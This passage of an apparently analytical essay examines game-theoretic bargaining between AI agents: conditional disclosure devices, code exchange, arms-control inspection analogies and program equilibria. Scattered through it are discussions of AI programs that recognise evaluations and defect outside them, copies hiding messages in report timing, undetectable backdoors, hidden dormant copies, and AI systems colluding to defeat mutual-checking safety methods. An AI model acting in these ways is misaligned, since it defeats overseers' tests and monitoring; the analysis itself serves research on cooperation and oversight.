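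B takes this gamble whenever it thinks the weapon is less than 50% likely. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives the general threshold, which is the weapon's effect on A's chance of winning divided by the sum of that effect and both sides' costs of war. Here it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 50%. More destructive wars lower the threshold, so B becomes more careful.

Now suppose that an armed A can prove it has the weapon without making the weapon less useful. The bargaining range for A's share is then 60 to 80. If the sides split the savings from peace equally, they settle at the midpoint, and A gets 70 instead of the 60 it expects from war. (If B could still make a final offer, it would offer 60, and A would gain nothing from the proof.)

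But if the proof lets B neutralise the weapon, A's chance of winning falls to 0.5. The range becomes 40 to 60, and its midpoint of 50 is less than the 60 A expects from fighting with its secret intact, so A keeps quiet and fights.

In this example, the midpoint in points equals A's chance of winning in percent, so A gains from proving its strength only if its chance stays above 60% afterwards. This means B must be able to undo less than half of the weapon's advantage. How much B can undo depends on the kind of strength A has. B can't remove A's extra factories or data centres by learning about them, but if A's advantage is a flaw in B's software, B may be able to repair the flaw within minutes.

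### When silence gives an agent away

If proof is safe, an agent may not be able to keep its strength private. Suppose A's chance of winning could be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, all equally likely, and A can prove which it is. If A always stayed silent, B would assume the average chance, 0.65. An A with a chance of 0.8 would therefore do better to prove it. B would then know that a silent A has at most 0.7 and would assume an average of 0.6, so an A with 0.7 would also prove its chance. The same reasoning then applies to an A with 0.6. Only an A with 0.5 has no reason to prove its chance, so B can infer that a silent A has a chance of 0.5.

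DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) traces this result, known as unraveling, to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. Unraveling prevents war in the hidden-weapon example. An armed A proves its strength and gets 70, so B correctly concludes that a silent A is unarmed, and an unarmed A accepts 40.

B can't infer from A's silence that A is unarmed if B is unsure whether A is able to prove anything. Suppose only half of armed agents have hardware that can attest to their code. If A is silent, the probability that it is armed is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. B offers 40, and the armed agents that couldn't prove their strength fight, so war breaks out 20% of the time instead of 40%.

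Wars can also happen because only some armed agents can prove their strength. Suppose B instead thinks A is 60% likely to have the weapon. If no agent can prove its strength, B offers everyone 60 and there is no war. If half of armed agents can prove their strength, and get 70 for doing so, a silent A is armed with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. B then offers silent agents 40, and war breaks out 30% of the time. Better technology for proving strength has lowered B's average payoff from 40 to 39 and an unarmed A's payoff from 60 to 40.

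B also learns less from A's silence if proof uses up a lot of resources. If proving its strength used up 12 of A's resources, an armed A would end up with 58 by doing so, and would prefer to fight. In some contests, players keep quiet even though proof uses up nothing and exposes no weakness. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives an example in which two firms bid for the same prize and both lose what they bid, much as states lose what they spend on an arms race. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and in one equilibrium neither firm reveals its value. A firm that values the prize at 0.8 then expects a profit of 0.32. If the firms could verify each other's values and let the one that values the prize more win with a tiny bid, the same firm would expect nearly 0.64.

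### Why strong and weak sides both hide

In September 1862, during the American Civil War, Confederate forces surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. Its commander, John Wilder, had refused several demands to surrender and had no reason to believe the Confederates' latest claim of overwhelming strength. When he asked to see for himself, a Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle.

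*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) uses this story to show that proof of strength can be convincing and easy to provide. It also explains why states often withhold such proof. Wilder could do little with what he saw, but a defender that learns where an attack will come can move its troops to meet it.

In Lindsey's model, an attacker chooses between a direct and an indirect plan, and the defender prepares for one or the other. Both sides know the direct plan's chances of success, but only the attacker knows the indirect plan's. A strong attacker has a good indirect plan, while a weak attacker's only useful plan is the direct one. The table gives the attacker's chance of winning for one set of parameter values.

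| | Defender prepares for the direct plan | Defender prepares for the indirect plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong attacker, indirect plan** | 62.5% | 50% |
| **Weak attacker, direct plan** | 40% | 50% |

Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 4. The attacker can prove whether it is strong or weak without losing anything, and the two sides then split the 8 they save by not fighting. A strong attacker gets 50 this way and a weak one gets 40, because in a war the informed defender would have prepared for the attacker's actual plan.

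Suppose attackers don't reveal their type and the defender prepares for the direct plan 60% of the time. A strong attacker wins 57.5% of the time and averages 53.5 after costs, so it prefers to fight. A weak attacker wins 44% of the time and averages 40, the same as it would get by revealing its type, so it is willing to fight some of the time. This is enough to leave the defender unsure which plan to prepare for. If 5% of attackers are strong and 60% are weak, war breaks out about 11% of the time. The remaining 35% have two equally good plans, so even an informed defender would have to guess which one they would use. Their share of the prize in a settlement reflects this, so they reveal their type and settle.

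Both strong and weak states hide their capabilities, the strong to surprise the defender and the weak to make it waste effort preparing for an attack they can't carry out. Before invading Sicily in 1943, the Allies led Germany to believe that they might attack Greece, though they had no realistic plan to do so. War can therefore follow from *overestimating* a rival, and a rival's willingness to fight doesn't prove that it is strong. In most earlier models, by contrast, only strong states fight, so free and credible proof of strength would prevent war.

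Lindsey proves that war happens in his model only if strong and weak attackers both sometimes fight. With the numbers above, strong and weak attackers can't both gain from war if each side loses more than about 5.6 from the fighting itself, so war would not happen. Very valuable surprises also tend to prevent war, because the defender makes a generous offer to avoid being surprised. Whether the model applies to AI agents depends on how destructive their wars would be. An agent that expected to disable its rival quickly and with few losses would have more reason to keep its plans secret than one that expected a long war.

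### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) applies similar reasoning to the weapons that states build before a war. Arming wastes resources, as war does, and one state could in principle let another watch it closely enough to be sure it isn't arming. But inspectors with enough access to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack it.

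Suppose A promises not to arm, and B's inspections catch A with probability *t* if it cheats. A gains 30 if it arms undetected and loses 20 if B catches it, so A keeps its promise only if *t* is at least 0.6. B gets 52 if it respects the agreement, or 40 + 25*t* if it attacks A using what its inspectors have learned, so B respects the agreement only if *t* is at most 0.48. No level of inspection satisfies both conditions, so no agreement is possible. If the inspections revealed less, so that an attack brought B only 40 + 15*t*, any *t* from 0.6 to 0.8 would work.

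Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections leaked nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. They conclude that fear of cheating isn't enough to explain why states arm, since inspection could remove it. States fail to agree because the inspected side can't trust the inspector not to exploit what it sees.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Their inference from silence was wrong because Iraq had a different secret to protect.

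Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They did not agree to limit armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The treaty that followed in 1987 relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

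According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, though it may not have caused all of that spending.

The trade-off is worst when the fact to be checked is hard to separate from other secrets. A missile factory has walls and doors where inspectors can place a sensor. A neural network may have no such divisions, because its weights mix behaviour with stored knowledge. Coe and Vaynman suggest that rivals can ease the problem with a neutral inspector that reports only whether the other side is complying, or with better ways to observe from outside. But the inspector must be honest and secure against spies from both sides.

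### Binding the reader before it reads

In online discussions of AI bargaining, some people argue that sufficiently rational agents would avoid these problems. In their view, wars happen because the two sides disagree about who would win. Agents that shared everything they knew would agree on each side's chances, divide the prize accordingly, and not fight.

Fearon accepts part of this argument. He follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Two AI systems with different designs might not, even after sharing all their evidence. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7. If the prize is worth 100 and war would destroy resources worth 10 on each side, A wants at least 70 and B wants at least 60, so no division satisfies both. But they could agree to fight over 1% of their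 resources, or to run a simulated war, and give the whole prize to the winner. A would expect about 80 and B about 70, so both would prefer this to a full-scale war.

A simulated war predicts the real one only if both sides include their secret weapons and plans. A small real war has the same problem, because a side may hold back a weapon that would work only once. For either to replace a full war, the loser would also have to be unable to use what it learned to fight again.

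The more promising idea is for B to commit to a deal before it sees A's proof. A claims a hidden advantage and wants a larger share, but says that proving the advantage would destroy it. B commits to giving A the larger share if the proof succeeds, whatever B learns from it. In the hidden-weapon example, B could commit to giving A 70 if it is armed and 40 if it isn't. B would average 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 48, compared with 44 from its best uninformed offer. An armed A would get 70 instead of 60, and an unarmed A would be no worse off.

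One objection is that A reveals information just by mentioning a secret advantage, since B may start looking for it. A can avoid this by asking for the same agreement whether or not it has one. A harder objection to answer is that A's secret may be a way to cheat on commitments. If so, B would discover a reason to distrust the agreement only after signing it.

A third objection is that A can't rely on B's commitment without inspecting the code that will carry it out, which might expose B's secrets too. Some critics conclude that the agents would have to merge before they could start to bargain. That may go too far, since B could send a simple representative whose code A could read, as long as the representative controlled everything B could use to exploit what B learned, including B's weapons.

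Even if agents can verify each other's strength, they may waste resources to become stronger. Suppose they settle at the midpoint of the range of deals that both prefer to war. An agent that raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points then gets another 10% of the disputed resources, so it is willing to spend almost that much on weapons it never expects to use. Optimists reply that agents could negotiate before either arms, and base the deal on how an arms race would have gone. However, a weaker agent that is growing quickly would still have a reason to delay negotiating.

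### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton turned the idea of binding the reader into a formal model. Each player has private information, called its type, and knows the probabilities of the other's possible types. A player can keep its type secret or disclose it, but can't disclose a false one. Each player submits a device that decides whether to disclose the player's type and what action to take. Both decisions can depend on the other player's device.

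Their main example is a war like the one above, except that A also has a weak point in one of two places. B can launch a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. Suppose that if B attacks the weak point, B gains 5 and A loses 15, and if B attacks the wrong place, B loses 8. Without more information, B would lose 1.5 on average by attacking, so it doesn't. But an inspection that shows whether A is armed also shows where its weak point is.

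An armed A now has good reason to refuse. If it discloses its code without conditions and settles at the midpoint, it gets 70 and then loses 15 to the sneak attack, which leaves it with 55. It expects 60 from war, so it stays silent and fights. A rival that remains free to attack can't persuade A to reveal its strength, even by offering a fair settlement.

With conditional disclosure, the two sides could submit these devices:

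- **A's device:** If B's device is the agreed one, let B inspect and accept the agreed share. Otherwise, reveal nothing and fight.
- **B's device:** If A's device is the agreed one, inspect A, give it 70 if it is armed and 40 if it isn't, and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, fight.

Like CliqueBot, each device only checks which device the other side has submitted, so neither has to predict the other's decision first. If B submits any other device, B learns nothing about the weak point and war follows.

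DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support payoffs in equilibrium if and only if the payoffs meet two conditions. Some combination of the players' actions, which may be chosen by a shared lottery, must produce them. Each player, knowing its own type but not the others', must also expect at least as much as it could get if the others did their best to punish it. This extends the folk theorem for program games to players with private information.

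Without the sneak attack, the second condition requires at least 60 for an armed A, at least 40 for an unarmed A, and an average of at least 32 for B, which is what B would get if A always fought. The 70-or-40 deal meets all three requirements. So does a deal that gives A 70 if armed and 50 if unarmed, even though B then averages only 42, less than the 44 it got by gambling on an offer of 40. B would accept this deal only because A's device threatens war if B refuses. The theorem shows that peace is possible, but not which peaceful deal the players will reach, and they could still fight over that.

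The result depends on verified disclosure. In an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges (2013), players could make binding commitments but not prove their types, so only deals that gave nobody a reason to lie were possible. The 70-or-40 deal would be ruled out, because an unarmed A would claim to be armed and collect 70.

Conditional disclosure matters when A cannot prove its strength without also revealing its weak point, as might happen if the proof requires showing a neural network's weights. If A could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough in this example, and the usual inference from silence would apply.

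### Programs that disclose

Devices that recognise only one exact partner are as fragile as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a version that evaluates other programs by their behaviour. It is based on Oesterheld's method, in which a program simulates its opponent but occasionally cooperates without checking.

The agreed action may now depend on the other side's type, so a program can't cooperate unconditionally until it has learned that type. Each program therefore makes two decisions, whether to disclose and how to act. With a small probability ε, it discloses without checking. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and discloses if that program would disclose in return and carry out the deal. It also discloses to a program that discloses in return and is punishing someone else's deviation, so that the punishers can coordinate. To choose its action, the program checks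 whether the others disclose and cooperate, and punishes them if they don't.

The programs all use a shared source of random numbers to determine when to cooperate without checking, so they all do this at the same depth of simulation. They can't detect how deep they are, so they can't distinguish a simulation from the real encounter.

The chain of simulations is certain to end once the random numbers trigger unconditional cooperation at two levels in a row. With ε at 0.05, that takes about 420 levels on average, compared with about 20 for Oesterheld's original program. The number of simulations also grows exponentially with depth, unless the programs save and reuse their results.

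Reducing ε makes the programs harder to exploit but the chains longer. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a player who submits a different program can gain at most

*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where *u* is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. If *u* is 100, the limit is about 10.8 when ε is 0.05 and about 2 when ε is 0.01. But at 0.01 the chain runs to about 10,100 levels on average. For agents that can check each other's devices directly, the exact-match version is far cheaper.

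Both versions assume that each side can verify which program governs the other's behaviour. An agent might show its source code to prove that it will disclose private information only under certain conditions, but DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the code itself may reveal all of that information. They suggest building agents in modules, so that an agent can show the code for its strategy while keeping its private information hidden in a separate module.

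The other suggestion is a sealed box. Each agent puts a copy of itself inside, and the copies read each other's full code. They then report only what the agreed programs would disclose and do. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box erases everything inside it. Both agents would have to trust the box, perhaps after building it together. A copy might still hide a message in the timing of its permitted reports. Cryptography might do the same job without a physical box.

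Developers may also need to coordinate long before their agents meet. If two companies train their agents separately, the agents may be unable to recognise commitments in each other's weights, and would then refuse to disclose.

Even when the devices work, B's commitment has to last as long as its knowledge is useful. If B's device controls its weapons for only a year and A's weak point takes two years to repair, B can attack in the second year. A hidden copy of B that received the inspection results could attack immediately.

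## Whether the effects cancel when both sides show their code

Most of the dangers described so far fall on an agent whose rival reads its code. If both agents show their code, both face these dangers. People use this symmetry to support several different conclusions, including that the dangers cancel, and each conclusion depends on its own premises.

### Equal exposure

When both agents show their code, one can still gain at the other's expense. The simplest argument that neither gains is that whatever B learns about A, A also learns about B, but this assumes that equal exposure has equal effects. In a zero-sum game, the changes in the two players' payoffs add up to zero, but neither change has to be zero. If disclosure raises B's average payoff by 0.3, it lowers A's by 0.3.

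Suppose A and B play matching pennies with deterministic programs that can read each other. A's program has time for 1,000 steps per move, and B's has time for 5,000. B's program can run A's in full, including any attempt by A to predict B, and then show the winning coin. A's program can't do the same, because a full run of B's program contains a full run of A's plus further steps. A has to stop early and fall back on a default, which B has already worked out, so B wins every round.

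Lewis and Richardson made a similar point about people in their 1966 paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. Michael Scriven had argued that nobody can predict a person who is determined not to be predicted, because that person can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do something else. Lewis and Richardson replied that the more one side calculates, the more the other has to calculate to keep up, so it may be impossible for both to finish. In that case, the side with enough computing power to finish gets its way.

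Memory matters as well as speed. In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) studied repeated matching pennies between machines with a fixed number of internal states. To win all but a finite number of rounds against a known machine with *n* states, an opponent needs about *n* states. If it knows only *n*, it needs roughly 2^*n*. For *n* = 30, disclosure reduces what the opponent needs from about a billion states to about 30. Hiding only the starting state gives little protection, since *n*² states, or 900, are always enough. Secrecy protects the smaller machine from all but enormous opponents, and a mutual exchange removes that protection.

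The players' roles can also matter. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) analyses endlessly repeated matching pennies between programs that see only who won each earlier round. If programs may run forever, and doing so counts as one of the two moves, the player who wants the moves to match has a winning strategy. Roughly, this player can match a program that never stops by never stopping itself, while its opponent would have to recognise that a program will never stop and then make the other move.

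Private randomness can make the effects cancel in matching pennies if each player has enough of it. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) reports an earlier result that near-equilibrium play over *n* rounds takes close to *n* random bits. An agent with only 600 private bits for 1,000 rounds can break even on average in 600 rounds, but a rival that can predict its moves in the other 400 will win them all, leaving the agent with an average of −0.4 per round.

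In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents can both gain by showing each other their code, because conditional cooperation raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 5. In other games, the same exchange can benefit one agent at the other's expense.

### Equal skill

Another version of the argument is that an agent clever enough to verify a rival's code will probably face a rival clever enough to fake it, so greater intelligence on both sides doesn't make verification easier.

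*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) suggested that very capable AI systems could copy themselves and let their rivals inspect the copies until satisfied. A reader asked how the rival would know that it had a true copy. One author agreed that the question was important and knew of no paper on program games that discussed it. The author thought advanced AIs might find solutions that people can't anticipate, but might equally find new ways to deceive each other. The author was unsure which side would benefit as both became smarter. Another reader pointed out that an inspector might also have to track every other copy of the rival, including copies that are switched off until a certain date.

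It is reasonable to be unsure which side will win, but that doesn't mean their chances are equal. The argument holds only if equal skill brings equal success, and for many tasks it doesn't.

| Task | Who has the easier job | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a file with an agreed copy | Checker | Any difference shows up in a direct comparison |
| Checking a formal proof | Checker | Each step follows simple rules |
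| Watching a new machine being built | Checker | Nothing is inside it at the start |
| Finding a backdoor in a network's weights | Faker | Some backdoors leave almost no statistical trace |
| Finding hidden copies or reserves | Faker | The checker has to search everywhere |
| Specifying every kind of harm in advance | Faker | One omission is enough |

For some of these tasks, making both sides more capable doesn't change which side has the advantage. If forging a digital signature takes about 2^128 operations, a forger that becomes a million times faster still needs as long as 2^108 operations took it before, while checking a signature remains easy. To succeed, the forger would need a mathematical shortcut. With a statistically undetectable backdoor, the advantage lies with the side hiding it, and a checker that becomes a million times faster gains practically nothing.

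For other tasks, the advantage depends on how much the faker has to falsify. If 1% of A's records are false, B has a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking 300 at random. If A has to falsify only one record in a million, B's chance falls to about 0.03%. B is therefore better off asking for evidence that A could fake only by falsifying many records.

The skills may also arrive at different times. Clifton notes that early AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect an opponent or build a more transparent successor. Even once they can build such a successor, it might take so long that they fall behind a rival that doesn't build one.

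### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

The most precise argument that the effects cancel comes from computer security. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions, publishing a system's source code helps attackers and defenders equally.

His model starts with software that has many flaws. The probability that flaw *i* is still undetected after *t* hours of random testing is e^(−*Eᵢt*), where *Eᵢ* measures how easily the flaw shows itself. Testers tend to find the obvious flaws early, and the obscure ones remain. In a large system, the overall rate at which testing reveals new flaws then falls roughly as

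*E* ≈ *K*/*t*,

where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Now suppose that hiding the source makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the defenders tested with the source and only the attackers have to work without it, the attackers find flaws at the lower rate *K*/(λ*t*). But if the defenders also tested without the source, their *t* hours were worth only *t*/λ. Putting *t*/λ in place of *t* gives

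*K*/(λ × *t*/λ) = *K*/*t*,

so λ cancels. For example, take *K* = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing. If everyone works with the source, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If everyone works without it, the defenders have done the equivalent of only 2,000 hours with the source and left more flaws behind, but each hour of the attacker's work is also worth a fifth as much. The attacker still needs about 10,000 hours.

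The effects therefore cancel only if defenders lose access to the source whenever attackers do. Anderson had in mind commercial software, where tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than the company's own staff. An AI agent always has its own source code, so hiding it slows only the rival. With the same numbers, B would need about 50,000 hours to find a flaw in A without the code and 10,000 with it. If both sides disclose, each becomes five times easier to attack, but the model doesn't imply that this harms them equally.

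Anderson was careful about the limits of his result. In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he wrote that he had not proved the two always equivalent. The model needs many independent flaws, which testers find at random and repair at once. He listed a number of ways in which real systems depart from this:

- Repairs take time, and vendors may prefer to keep quiet about flaws.
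- Flaws can be related. Banks had used certain security processors for about 20 years when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and many more attacks soon followed.
- Testers concentrate on what interests them, and hostile testers are often better than paid ones.
- A large number of rare flaws favours attack. If a system has a million flaws and each takes a billion hours to find on average, an attacker finds one in about 1,000 hours. A defender that works for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, so it has only about a 0.1% chance of having found the attacker's.

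AI bug-finding meets some of these conditions better than others. Ordinary software still has plenty of flaws, but it is less clear whether AI systems find them at random. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo had three leading models search the same three open-source projects. Of the 121 distinct potential flaws they found, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. The models may be sampling at random from a large pool, as Anderson assumed, or each may be better at finding certain kinds of flaw. Either way, a defender that searches with one model can miss most of what an attacker finds with another.

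The condition that defenders repair flaws at once is not met. According to Anthropic figures in Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, a typical serious flaw took about two weeks to patch, and developers had patched only 75 of 530 reported flaws. A study that Bressers (2026) discusses in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* suggests that automatic repair is not yet dependable. Meanwhile, attackers have become faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before the repair is released.

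Rivals may also choose not to repair flaws. If A and B run some of the same software, A can report a flaw so that the software's maker repairs it for everyone, or keep it to attack B and remain exposed to it. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* models two states facing this choice in two games. In both games, at least one state has an incentive to keep flaws for attack.

As AI makes both sides better at finding bugs, the advantage may shift to the attacker and then back to the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that equal growth in the two sides' efforts tends to have this effect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds each flaw independently with probability *q*, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker is left with 100*q*(1 − *q*) usable flaws on average. That is 9 when *q* is 10%, 25 when *q* is 50%,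 9 again when *q* is 90%, and about 1 when *q* is 99%. Two superintelligent agents might well find nearly every flaw, leaving few for an attacker to use, but this would protect them only against attacks on software flaws, and only if they install their repairs in time.

### If the rival reasons the same way

A different kind of argument treats an agent's own decision as evidence of what its rival will decide. If B reasons as A does and faces the same choice, whatever persuades A to disclose will persuade B too. A should therefore disclose and expect B to do the same.

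How similar do they have to be? Suppose that disclosure has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both get 5 if both disclose and 1 if neither does, and if only one discloses, it gets 0 and the other gets 6. Let *c* be the probability that B discloses if A does, and *d* the probability that B discloses if A doesn't. A averages 5*c* by disclosing and 1 + 5*d* by staying silent, so disclosing is better when

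*c* − *d* > 1/5.

If B matches A's choice with the same probability *s* whatever A does, this requires *s* to exceed 0.6. If an agent that disclosed alone got −20 instead of 0, *s* would have to exceed about 0.87.

A record of matching choices doesn't show that the condition holds. Two agents that each disclose 90% of the time for unrelated reasons will match 82% of the time. But in that case *c* and *d* are both 0.9, so A's choice gives no information about B's, and A does better to stay silent. The condition depends on whether the two decisions come from the same reasoning. Even if they do, some decision theorists would say the correlation shouldn't count in favour of disclosing, because A's choice doesn't cause B's.

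The argument is most convincing for exact copies in identical positions. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), earlier work in decision theory on cooperating with one's own copies had discussed only informally whether to cooperate with agents that are not exact copies. Rivals may have some evidence of similarity without seeing any code. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of agents that know little more than that they come from the same model family or company. Stronger evidence would probably have to come from the code itself, which the agents have not yet agreed to show. A rival that wants A to disclose first also has a reason to exaggerate their similarity.

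Two agents that reason identically can still make different choices. If both follow the rule "disclose unless you have a secret weapon" and only A has one, only B will disclose.

### Who shows first

If A shows its code first, B can read it and then refuse to show its own. A staged exchange, in which the agents take turns showing small parts of their code, reduces this risk.

Suppose an agent could gain 20 by breaking off and attacking after reading all of its rival's code and showing none of its own, while a completed exchange leads to an agreement worth 4 to each side. If A shows everything at once, B does better to break off. If they trade the code in ten equally useful parts, B is never more than one part ahead and would gain only 2 by breaking off, so it does better to continue. With these figures, any number of parts above five is enough.

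Exchanging code in parts works only if the agreement is still worth having at the end and the parts are about equally useful, which is rare. If one part contains a weak point worth 15 to an attacker, B will stop the exchange as soon as it has read that part. The agents can repair such weak points and replace their passwords before they start, but the value of a neural network's weights is harder to spread out, because the network may work nearly as well without a few of them.

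Each side should also publish a hash of every part of its code before the exchange begins, so that neither can rewrite its later parts in response to what it has read. The hashes don't prove that the code is authentic, since an agent can prepare a complete false program in advance.

In a finer-grained version from cryptography, each agent encrypts its code and hands over the encrypted file. The agents then take turns revealing their keys one binary digit at a time, with some way of checking that each digit is genuine. If B stops when it still needs 39 digits and A needs 40, A has twice as many possible keys to try. That is nearly fair if both have the same computing power. But if B has 1,000 times as much, it can stop early, find its remaining digits in a day, and leave A searching for more than five years. The sealed box from the previous section would avoid this problem because neither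 agent has to go first.

### Differences that remain after a fair exchange

Even if both agents reveal all their code, they may not learn equally useful things. An agent with more computing power can run its rival in thousands of situations and search its code for flaws, while the smaller agent may be unable to run the larger one even once. The smaller agent is better off asking for code that comes with proofs.

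An agent that relies more on secrets has more to lose from mutual disclosure. If A's strength comes from its factories and B's comes from an unrepaired flaw in A's software, disclosure removes B's advantage but not A's. B would do better to insist on conditional disclosure, as described in the previous section.

The speed of repairs matters when each side finds flaws in the other's code. If A can update all its copies in a day and B needs two weeks, B remains exposed for 13 days after A has finished. B could ask for a delay between the inspection and any access to weapons, but the delay would only help if B could enforce it.

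Finally, one side may have more **worth copying**. Suppose A and B have the same hardware, but A's methods make it three times as productive, giving it a capacity of 30 against B's 10. Once B copies those methods after the exchange, its capacity also rises to 30. If an agent's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total capacity, A's chance falls from 75% to 50%. A may still gain from having a more productive partner if the two mainly trade with each other, but if war is still possible, A has good reason to demand payment for its methods or leave them out of what it shows.

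## Revealing only part of a program

If A withholds its methods, passwords and weak points, B has less to copy or attack, but also less evidence about what A will do. Both sides therefore need to know how much B must see to cooperate safely, and how A can reveal only that much.

### Undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues extended program games to cover partial disclosure. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be, and it depends on which program the opponent submitted. If the belief always identifies that program with certainty, the game is an ordinary program game. If it is the same whatever the opponent submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in secret.

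In this model, a version of DupocBot looks for a proof that each program on the list would cooperate with it. It adds up the probabilities of the programs that pass and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. Suppose the belief is 50% DupocBot, 30% a program that always cooperates and 20% a program that always defects. The first two pass, so the total is 80%, and this version cooperates if its caution is 80% or less. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can lose, because its opponent may be the program that always defects.

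Cooperation breaks down if players can change what their programs do without changing what their opponents see. Player A has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, some other program gives player B the same belief but takes that action when it receives that belief. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria without randomisation lead to exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary game's equilibria without randomisation.

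To see why, suppose two programs are in equilibrium but A's action isn't a best response to B's. A could switch to a program that takes the best response and gives B the same belief as before. B's program would receive the same input and take the same action, so A would gain, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Each action must therefore be a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if two actions form a Nash equilibrium, two programs that take those actions regardless of their input form a program equilibrium.

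The Prisoner's Dilemma then allows only mutual defection, and in Chicken the drivers can no longer agree that both will swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player with undetectable deviations is enough to prevent cooperation. By the argument above, that player must defect, and its opponent will defect too, because it gets at least 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

However, the theorem applies only if every program has a lookalike that takes the other action. If A can submit even one program that B cannot mistake for any other, the theorem no longer applies to A, and cooperation may be possible even though B learns nothing about A's other options.

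### Tests that a program can recognise

If B can only test A's program, B cannot tell an honest program from one that defects on every input outside the test. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters betrayal only if the program cannot distinguish the real encounter from a test, which is a concern with AI systems that can tell when people are evaluating them.

If the program really can't tell the difference, B may need very few tests. With the payoffs from the first section, suppose A's program defects with probability *q* on this kind of input, and B cooperates only if the program cooperated in a single test. The program passes with probability 1 − *q* and then averages 5 + *q*. If it fails, it gets at most 1. Its average is therefore at most

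(1 − *q*)(5 + *q*) + *q* = 5 − 3*q* − *q*²,

which is highest when *q* is 0. If betraying a cooperator brought 25 instead of 6, B would need five tests to remove the temptation. So B should put most of its effort into making the tests realistic, and only then into running more of them.

### How cooperation depends on transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency the eight programs from their earlier simulations needed to cooperate. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. Players received a signal about their opponent's identity, which the researchers blurred in two ways. The first made programs harder to tell apart if they acted alike against the same opponents, and the second made them harder to tell apart if their code was similar. The researchers defined transparency as the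 fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, and tried levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with nine levels of caution.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With signals based on behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled.

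These thresholds are probably too optimistic for rivals. None of the eight programs was written to imitate another, but a rival could write a defector that resembles DupocBot as closely as possible. The results also assume one answer to the unsolved question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. The researchers did not prove that more information helps in every game.

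They also had a reason to want less cooperation. Some safety methods have AI systems check each other, and the systems could defeat these methods by colluding. Someone running such a system might therefore deliberately keep transparency below the threshold.

### A single similarity score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lets each program see only a single score that measures how different the two players' programs are. The paper proves that some score of this kind can support any combination of strategies that gives each player at least its minimax value, which matches Tennenholtz's result for programs that read each other in full. It is enough for the score to be 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. Like CliqueBot, each program plays its part of the deal if the programs match and punishes the other player if they don't, but it relies on the score instead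 of comparing the programs itself.

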